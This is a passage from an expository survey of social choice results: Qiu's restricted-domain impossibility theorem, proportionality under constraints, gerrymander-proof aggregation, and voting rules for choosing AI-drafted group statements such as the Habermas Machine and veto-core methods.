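Qiu's *strong* theorem allows restrictions on which lists are permitted. On a given issue, the ordering "x above y" is *privileged* if swapping x and y in every permitted list that ranks y above x always gives another permitted list. The *privilege graph* of the issue has a point for each outcome and an arrow from x to y whenever "x above y" is privileged.

In Qiu's example, a jury considers three defendants, one accused of a $5,000 burglary, one of a $50,000 burglary and one of fraud. For each defendant, the jury ranks acquittal, community service and prison. The jurors consider it unfair to punish the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger one.

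- For the smaller burglary, moving a milder sentence up never makes the list unfair, but moving a harsher one up can. The arrows run from acquittal to community service to prison.
- For the larger burglary, the arrows run the other way, from prison to community service to acquittal.
- The fraud has nothing to do with the burglaries, so the jury may rank its outcomes in any order. There are arrows in both directions between all three.

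Defaults also create arrows. If a court has already sentenced a defendant to community service and the jury is inclined to keep that sentence, arrows run from community service to the other two outcomes.

The strong theorem applies when the privilege graph of at least one issue contains a directed cycle through three or more outcomes. In the example, the fraud case alone meets this condition. When the theorem applies, no mechanism can meet the three axioms for every population, even though independence and convergence now apply only to pairs of outcomes with arrows in both directions.

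This cycle lies in the set of permitted lists, not in anyone's preferences, so it would exist even if every citizen ranked the three sentences identically. It gives the jury complete freedom over these outcomes, because repeated swaps along the arrows can put them in any order without changing anything else. Arrow's problem then arises among these outcomes.

Majority cycles appear only in the proof, which needs a population for which the axioms conflict. Qiu uses the three-way cycle with groups of unequal size: 2/9 of the people rank x-y-z, 3/9 rank y-z-x and 4/9 rank z-x-y. If everyone's preferences about the fraud were single-peaked on a scale from mild to harsh, voting on each pair would produce a consistent ranking.

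One of Qiu's lemmas is wrong, but the theorem still holds. The lemma states that if there are arrows from x to y and from y to z, there is also one from x to z. Suppose the only permitted rankings are z-x-y, y-x-z and x-y-z. The arrows from x to y and from y to z exist, but the arrow from x to z does not, because swapping x and z in z-x-y gives x-z-y, which is not permitted. The impossibility proof requires only that the swaps reach every order around a directed cycle, and they do.

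Qiu calls the cycle condition necessary and sufficient, but proves only a weaker form of the converse. For each privilege graph without such a cycle, Qiu constructs one set of permitted lists whose graph is the given one, possibly with extra arrows, and for which some mechanism meets the axioms. The construction fixes the order of all outcomes except for some separate neighbouring pairs, and a majority vote settles each of those. Other permitted sets may have the same graph, and it is an open question whether suitable mechanisms exist for all of them.

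A related field, judgment aggregation, has a complete result for yes-or-no questions. In this field, the restrictions apply to both individual and collective answers, and the rule must settle each question separately. *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (2015) reports Dokow and Holzman's proof that dictatorships are the only such rules that respect unanimous answers if and only if the permitted set is "totally blocked" and is not an affine subspace. Roughly, a set is totally blocked if any answer to any question can follow from any answer to any other, as *Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue* (2015) explains. An affine subspace is defined by parity conditions, such as an even number of yes answers. The six permitted combinations for a, b and c are totally blocked and do not form an affine subspace.

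### Minorities and permitted outcomes

Qiu's three axioms do not require proportional influence, and they allow a mechanism either to ignore minorities or to give one person a veto. Suppose x and y are the only outcomes whose order is open. Majority voting gives a minority no influence over that order, yet it meets the axioms except in exact ties, where two samples can easily give opposite results and so violate independence. Qiu overlooks this case in the proof. Another mechanism meets all three axioms but ranks x above y unless everyone in the sample prefers y, so a single sampled person can keep x ahead.

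Convergence excludes proportional influence from the start, so the impossibility does not show that such influence is unattainable either. In the 60/40 profile, a random dictatorship that copies one sampled person's ranking puts a above b 60 per cent of the time, however large the sample. Convergence requires that probability to approach 0 or 100 per cent as the sample grows. Random dictatorship is also efficient, and the chance that it ranks x above y depends only on how people compare the two. Anyone who accepts lotteries can therefore keep proportionality by dropping convergence.

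Restrictions on the outcome can also make proportionality impossible. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024) gives an example with two people and two proposals, where exactly one proposal must pass. One person wants only the first to pass and the other wants only the second. Proportionality would give each person their way on one proposal, but any permitted outcome gives one person their way on both and the other on neither. The paper's axioms therefore let a group complain only if changing some decisions in its favour would give another permitted outcome. Even then, the axioms can be guaranteed only under limited kinds of restriction.

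*A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) extends two well-known rules, PAV and a sequential rule by Phragmén, to general restrictions on which sets of decisions are permitted. Both rules satisfy the paper's proportionality axioms if and only if the permitted sets form a *matroid*. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) gives the defining condition: if one permitted set is smaller than another, the smaller set can be extended to another permitted set by adding some member of the larger one.

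Unconnected decisions meet this condition, but the two proposals do not. The set containing only "pass the first" is smaller than the set "reject the first, pass the second", but neither decision in the larger set can be added to the smaller one. Freedom therefore creates the conflict between Qiu's axioms but makes proportionality easier to achieve.

### Whether trained models have such cycles

Qiu suggests that language models have privileged orderings because they tend to treat similar cases alike and fall back on defaults, but acknowledges that these are only tendencies. The theorem requires that a model be able to put three answers to one prompt in any order without changing its ranking of the answers to any other prompt. Neural networks use the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one usually affects others, and this exact condition therefore probably fails for most real models.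 A version that tolerated small side effects would be more relevant, but Qiu does not prove one.

Escaping the theorem may not be an improvement. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that language models have far too few parameters to represent every possible reward. In their smallest example, a model with one parameter θ gives three answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Except at θ = 0, where all three tie, it can rank them only 1-3-2 or 2-3-1. The privilege graph has arrows only between answers 1 and 2, so it contains no cycle of three.

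Yet answer 3 can never come first, even if everybody likes it best. Efficiency does not rule this out, because no permitted swap moves answer 3 up. Training can also rank answers 1 and 2 in the wrong order. Suppose people tend to prefer 2 to 1 and 1 to 3, but most of the data compare 1 with 3. Direct preference optimisation then raises θ to favour 1 over 3, which pushes 2 to the bottom.

### Gerrymandering

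When people vote through representatives, the result can depend on how voters are divided into districts. Drawing district boundaries to exploit this is called gerrymandering. Mori (2026) asks in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* whether any rule for combining rankings is immune to it.

The test is an axiom called *representative consistency*. Apply the rule within each district, replace every resident's ranking with the district's collective ranking, and apply the rule again. The result must be the same as if the rule had combined everyone's own rankings directly, however the districts divide the people. Each district thus counts in proportion to its population. In symbols, if a group J consists of districts K₁ to Kₘ, then

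f(J) = f(f(K₁) for everyone in K₁, …, f(Kₘ) for everyone in Kₘ).

Majority voting fails this test on the 60/40 profile. Take 15 people in the same proportions, nine with the ranking a-b-c and six with b-c-a, and divide them into five districts of three:

| Districts | Residents of each | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | one a-b-c, two b-c-a | b-c-a |
| 4 and 5 | three a-b-c | a-b-c |

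Nine people now count as supporters of b-c-a, so b wins although nine of the 15 rank a first. The minority benefits only because of the district boundaries. With other boundaries, a wins four of the five districts.

An even smaller example is possible if every district has one vote whatever its size. In *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, Bervoets and Merlin (2010) put three supporters of a in one district and give each of two supporters of b a district of their own. Option b then wins by two districts to one. Representative consistency weights districts by population, so it would not count this as a failure of majority voting.

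Mori proved that no rule can combine representative consistency with weak Pareto, *anonymity* (it does not matter who holds which ranking) and *neutrality* (the rule treats all options alike). The theorem requires at least four options and a countably infinite pool of people, from which the rule combines the rankings of finite groups of any size. Both individual and collective rankings may include ties.

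The proof builds on *Consistent representative democracy* (Chambers, 2007), which shows that if the number of possible results is finite, any anonymous rule that respects unanimity and representative consistency must ignore how many people hold each view. An earlier working paper, *An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers, 2005), explains why. Only the proportions of votes can matter, and with finitely many results, two different proportions must produce the same result. Districts of equal size with the same result are interchangeable, so adding the same voters to each keeps their results equal. Repeating this step extends the equality to every proportion except 0 and 100 per cent.

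A single dissenter therefore counts as much as half the population. Bervoets and Merlin similarly found that, in their unweighted model, any gerrymander-proof system that respects unanimity within districts lets each voter overturn an otherwise unanimous result, unless the winner is fixed in advance.

Mori's contradiction comes from combining the same people in different orders. Suppose three people rank four options w-x-y-z, y-z-w-x and x-w-z-y.

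1. Put the first two in one district. Swapping w with y and x with z exchanges their rankings, so w must tie with y and x with z. Both people prefer w to x, so w and y come above x and z. The third person also ranks w above z, so by weak Pareto the final result does too.
2. Now put the last two in one district instead. Their rankings are exact opposites. Suppose that opposites produce a complete tie. The first person's ranking and its opposite would then also produce a complete tie, and adding another copy of the first ranking changes nothing, because numbers do not matter. Adding the first person to the tied district therefore leaves a complete tie, so w ties with z.

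The two results contradict each other. Opposite rankings could also produce a tie between the middle two options, ranked above a tie between the outer two, or the reverse. Mori rules out both outcomes with similar regroupings.

With three options, exactly two rules meet all four axioms. The first puts every option that somebody ranks first in a tie at the top, then repeats this with the remaining options. The second puts every option that somebody ranks last in a tie at the bottom, then repeats this with the remaining options. In the 60/40 profile, the first rule ties a and b above c, while the second puts b first and ties a with c. The second rule thus agrees with the proportional veto core, but it would still put b first if only one person in a hundred ranked a last.

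### What each relaxation permits

Mori shows that all four axioms are necessary for the theorem by dropping each in turn:

- **Representative consistency.** Borda scoring meets the other three axioms. It also satisfies the weaker consistency condition that Young studied, which applies only when districts agree on a winner.
- **Weak Pareto.** The rule can declare a complete tie every time.
- **Anonymity.** The rule can put all people in a fixed order and follow whoever comes first among those present. That person's ranking prevails in their district and then in the final count.
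- **Neutrality.** The rule can put all possible rankings in a fixed order and choose the first that anybody holds. If the status quo comes first, one supporter is enough to preserve it.

Only Borda scoring takes any account of how many people hold each view.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to change the form of the result. Chambers notes that proportional representation is immune to gerrymandering because its result is the make-up of a governing body rather than a single option. In the example with 15 people, b's supporters get two thirds of the seats from three districts and none from the other two, which gives them 40 per cent overall, their share of the population. Lotteries work the same way.

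For two options, Chambers also constructs gerrymander-proof lotteries that come as close as one likes to majority rule. This does not extend to three or more options, where the proportional rule is the only gerrymander-proof rule under which an option's share never falls when everyone gives it at least as much support as before.

Asking people for more detailed preferences does not by itself resolve the conflict. Mori proved a version of the theorem where people compare lotteries, which reveals how strongly each person prefers one option to another relative to that person's other preferences. The four axioms still conflict, even with three options and a finite pool of people. Strong Pareto, where one person's strict preference decides if nobody else objects, is incompatible with representative consistency even without assuming anonymity or neutrality.

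Numbers that mean the same for everyone would avoid the problem, because the population-weighted average of district averages is the overall average. Rankings do not provide such numbers, so a developer who combines raters' rankings into one ranking per country and then combines those rankings can get a different result from one who pools all the raters. If each country instead submits its raters' rankings in their true proportions, pooling them by population gives the same collection of rankings however the raters are divided.

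## AI-written statements for a divided group

The voting rules in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of options. A language model can write new options, including compromises that nobody in the group had thought of. But a group with many drafts still needs a rule for choosing one, and that rule determines how much a minority's preferences count.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

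1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks one.
3. The members see several winners of such elections and rank them. A real vote picks the initial group statement.
4. Each member writes a critique. The machine drafts revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too.
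5. The members choose between the initial and the revised winner.

According to Chooi and colleagues, each simulated election has 16 drafts, the members see four winners, and both kinds of election use the *Schulze rule*. This rule is based on chains of majority wins, such as x over y and y over z. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. Option x defeats z if the strongest chain from x to z is stronger than the strongest chain back, and an undefeated option wins. In the unequal cycle from the reward-model section, 65 people prefer a to b, 75 prefer b to c and 60 prefer c to a. The chain from a through b to c has strength 65, and the chain from c back to a has strength 60, so a wins. A Condorcet winner always wins, because no chain leads back to it.

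Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six to compare the machine with human mediators. One member of each group served as the mediator and earned a bonus for statements the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

The main experiments covered 1,047 discussions. Members preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two thirds of the time. The gap between the shares of members on the two sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge.

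### What happened to minority views

About 77 per cent of the discussions began with a disagreement. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent, so opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues also calculated how much weight each group statement gave to minority opinions, by converting each text into a list of numbers and placing it on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

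This is good evidence that the machine does not simply ignore minorities. But a statement can give the minority's views a third of the weight and still be the one the minority likes least. Outside raters thought the machine captured the majority's view better than human mediators did, but found no significant difference in whether it included the minority's view. The weights are also averages, and Chooi and colleagues object that they guarantee nothing to the minority in any particular group.

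### A slight majority's favourite draft

Suppose the drafts on the voting age are these:

- a: lower it to 16.
- b: try 16 in local elections first.
- c: keep it at 18.

If people rank the AI-written statements as in the 60/40 profile, the Schulze rule picks *a*, the minority's last choice, and would still pick it if the split were 51 to 49. Under the proportional veto core, each group can block a share of the options matching its size, which leaves only *b*. A group of five that splits three to two gives the same results.

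The simulated elections make the problem worse. If every batch of 16 drafts includes at least one version of a, and the model predicts everyone's ranking correctly, each simulated election picks a version of a. The members then see four versions of a, and even a veto in the real vote could not produce b. The minority can influence the outcome mainly by writing critiques that change the next drafts. This fits the rise in minority weight after the critiques, which Tessler and colleagues explain similarly.

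They chose the Schulze rule, which has a property called *independence of clones* that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Chooi and colleagues see a danger in this property. If a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule picks it because the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one.

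### A veto over statements that nobody can list

The ordinary veto core counts options, which is impossible when a model can write endlessly many. Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability. Suppose a model with a fixed prompt writes each statement with some probability, and there are n people. A group T blocks a statement x if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to x, and

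probability of S > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The statements that no group blocks form the *ε-core*. With finitely many equally likely statements and ε = 0, this is the ordinary veto core.

A positive ε is necessary because an unlimited supply of statements may always contain a better one. Suppose the model writes statement number i with probability 1/2ⁱ and everybody prefers higher numbers. If ε is zero, the whole population blocks every statement in favour of the next one. If ε is 0.01, nobody can block the seventh statement or any later one, because the better statements have a combined probability below 1 per cent.

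In general, a random statement is in the ε-core with probability at least ε. To see why, let each person in turn strike out the remaining statements they like least, up to a total probability of (1 − ε)/n. The statements left have a total probability of at least ε, and no group blocks any of them.

A statement's *critical ε* is the smallest ε at which nobody blocks it, and it measures how far the statement violates the veto. In the 60/40 profile with equally likely drafts, the critical ε is 0 for b and 2/3 + 0.4 − 1, or about 0.067, for a.

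The result depends heavily on how often the model writes each statement. In the earlier example, a minority can exclude the insult because the model rarely writes it. If the model writes statement *a* more than 40 per cent of the time, the 40 can no longer block *a*, while the 60 can block *b*, so the core contains only *a*. One of the paper's suggestions is to pick a person at random and have the model write from that person's point of view. If the model then always wrote that person's first choice, it would write *a* 60 per cent of the time, and the minority would lose all protection.

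In a related result, Chooi and colleagues prove that a majority's first choice is essentially the only statement in the core if it has more than half of everyone's total utility and each statement's probability equals its share of that total. They welcome this because it takes strength of preference into account. The result also means that whoever chooses the prompt can weaken a minority's veto without changing the voting rule.

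### How many statements and questions it takes

To find a statement in the ε-core, the procedure first draws τ statements from the model. It then picks people at random, one at a time, and each strikes out the remaining statement they like least. The last one left is in the ε-core with probability at least 1 − δ if

τ = (8/ε²) log[(32/(ε²δ)) log(32/(ε²δ))].

This number does not depend on the size of the population, but for ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent certainty it is about 10,800 statements, and halving ε more than quadruples it. Nobody can pick a least favourite from thousands of texts. Finding it by pairwise comparison would take about 58 million comparisons in total, so AI models would have to predict most of the answers to provide a guarantee this strong.

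No method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose there are two statements, people are evenly split between them, and the model writes one of them with probability slightly more than ε above one half. Only that statement is in the ε-core. Identifying it amounts to detecting a small bias in a coin, which takes a number of draws from the model proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². If the model instead writes both equally often and the population slightly favors one, the same argument applies to the number of people the procedure must query.

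Drawing a good statement is much easier than recognising one. Thirty draws give a 95 per cent chance that at least one is in the 0.1-core, and the 16 drafts in one of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections would give at least an 81 per cent chance.

### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested much smaller samples. For each of six political topics, the language model gpt-5-mini played 100 invented Americans, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The table gives the winners' average critical ε, calculated over all 100 voters, in percentage points. Veto by consumption is the eating rule from *Computing the proportional veto core*.

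| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Borda scoring | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| New AI statement, topic only | 1.03 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| New AI statement, voters described | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

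The veto rule did best on every topic, and plurality did worse than a random choice. The Schulze rule's average violation was far below the 6.7 points for *a* in the 60/40 profile. On abortion, three quarters of its winners had a critical ε below 0.01, but the critical ε reached about 0.14 in the worst 1 per cent of cases. Borda scoring was just as bad in its worst cases.

Chooi and colleagues found the same order of rules in real rankings from the Habermas Machine experiment. Every rule averaged below 0.02, compared with 0.16 for a random statement, so violations as large as the one in the 60/40 profile must have occurred in fewer than a third of those elections. The Schulze rule does permit the outcomes it is criticized for, but they seem to be the exception.

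### Sets of acceptable options

Sometimes a group need not choose a single winner. It may only have to decide which answers an AI system is allowed to give, and leave the final choice for later. Dong and colleagues, who proposed the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, studied this problem under the name *collective consent*. People rank the options and mark those they find acceptable. The result is a set of any size, possibly empty. They want three things from it:

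- **Sufficient support.** Every option in the set has the approval of at least a fixed share of people.
- **Minority protection.** A group can exclude a share of the options that grows with its size, whatever everyone else reports.
- **No clearly inferior options.** If everybody approves some options, the set contains no others.

The simplest method, an approval threshold, accepts every option that enough people approve. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option without regard to the others, treat all people alike, treat equally ranked options alike and never reject an option because it gains an approval. With a threshold of one half, a group of up to half the people cannot exclude anything. With a threshold of 90 per cent, any group above 10 per cent can exclude everything, while smaller groups can exclude nothing. A method that judges each option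 separately therefore cannot protect groups in proportion to their size.

Their *disapproval veto core* lets a group of s people out of n veto a share s/n of the options, as in the usual proportional veto, but only options its members disapprove of. The core is never empty, but it guarantees no minimum level of approval. Doubling everyone's veto guarantees that at least half the people approve each accepted option, but it also doubles the veto power of tiny groups.

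The Approval-Weighted Veto Core guarantees the same majority approval with a veto of s/(n − s). A group of 10 in 100 can then exclude 11 per cent of the options, instead of 20 per cent under the doubled veto, and a group of 40 can exclude 67 per cent. The price is that the set may be empty, as the two running examples show:

| Method | 60/40 profile, top two acceptable | 60/40 profile, only first choice acceptable | Three-way cycle, top two acceptable |
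|---|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | a, b | a | a, b, c |
| Disapproval veto core | b | b | a, b, c |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | b | nothing | nothing |

In the middle column, only option a has majority approval, and the 40 veto it. Majority support, proportional protection and a non-empty set are therefore incompatible even without a cycle. An empty set may be tolerable if a system can decline to answer, but not if the group has to publish a statement.

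To also exclude clearly inferior options, Dong and colleagues apply a majority comparison to the options that survive the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. If the comparison produces a cycle, they keep every option in it because they do not need a single winner. This combination meets all three demands, but it can return no options.

They tested the methods on five collections of preferences. One contains 319 elections in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of these elections, majority approval accepted an answer that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 of them, the disapproval veto core accepted an answer with less than majority approval.

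### Whether vetoes favour bland statements

If every group can strike out what it most dislikes, the remaining statement may be too vague for anyone to object to. Neither Chooi and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues measured vagueness, so the evidence for this is indirect.

Some of the evidence supports the worry that a generic middle position can score well on the veto measure. The language model that was given the topic but no information about the voters wrote statements on abortion that did slightly better than the Schulze winners. On healthcare, though, such statements did no better than a random choice, and on trust in elections they did much worse. When all the voters were conservatives, the generic statement on abortion had an average critical ε of 0.28, worse than the 0.18 for a random statement and the 0.001 for veto by consumption. Statements do well on the veto measure when they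 suit the particular group, and a generic compromise often does not.

The experiment could not show whether a veto favours bland statements over bold ones, because few of its statements were bold. Chooi and colleagues had instructed the model to write every statement to bridge different viewpoints. On policing, the simulated voters rated their agreement with the statements at 8.9 out of 10 on average.

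Low support is a better-documented problem than vagueness. In the nine political elections that Dong and colleagues studied, the least popular option in the disapproval veto core was typically approved by only 4 per cent of voters, though a sensible rule would pick a more popular option from the core.

There are usually several statements to choose from. On abortion, 58 per cent of all statements had a critical ε below 0.01, and on the other five topics more than 70 per cent did. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the statement with the highest Borda score within the core. A group could also ask readers which statement in the core is the most informative. In the 60/40 profile neither method changes the result, because b is the only statement in the core.
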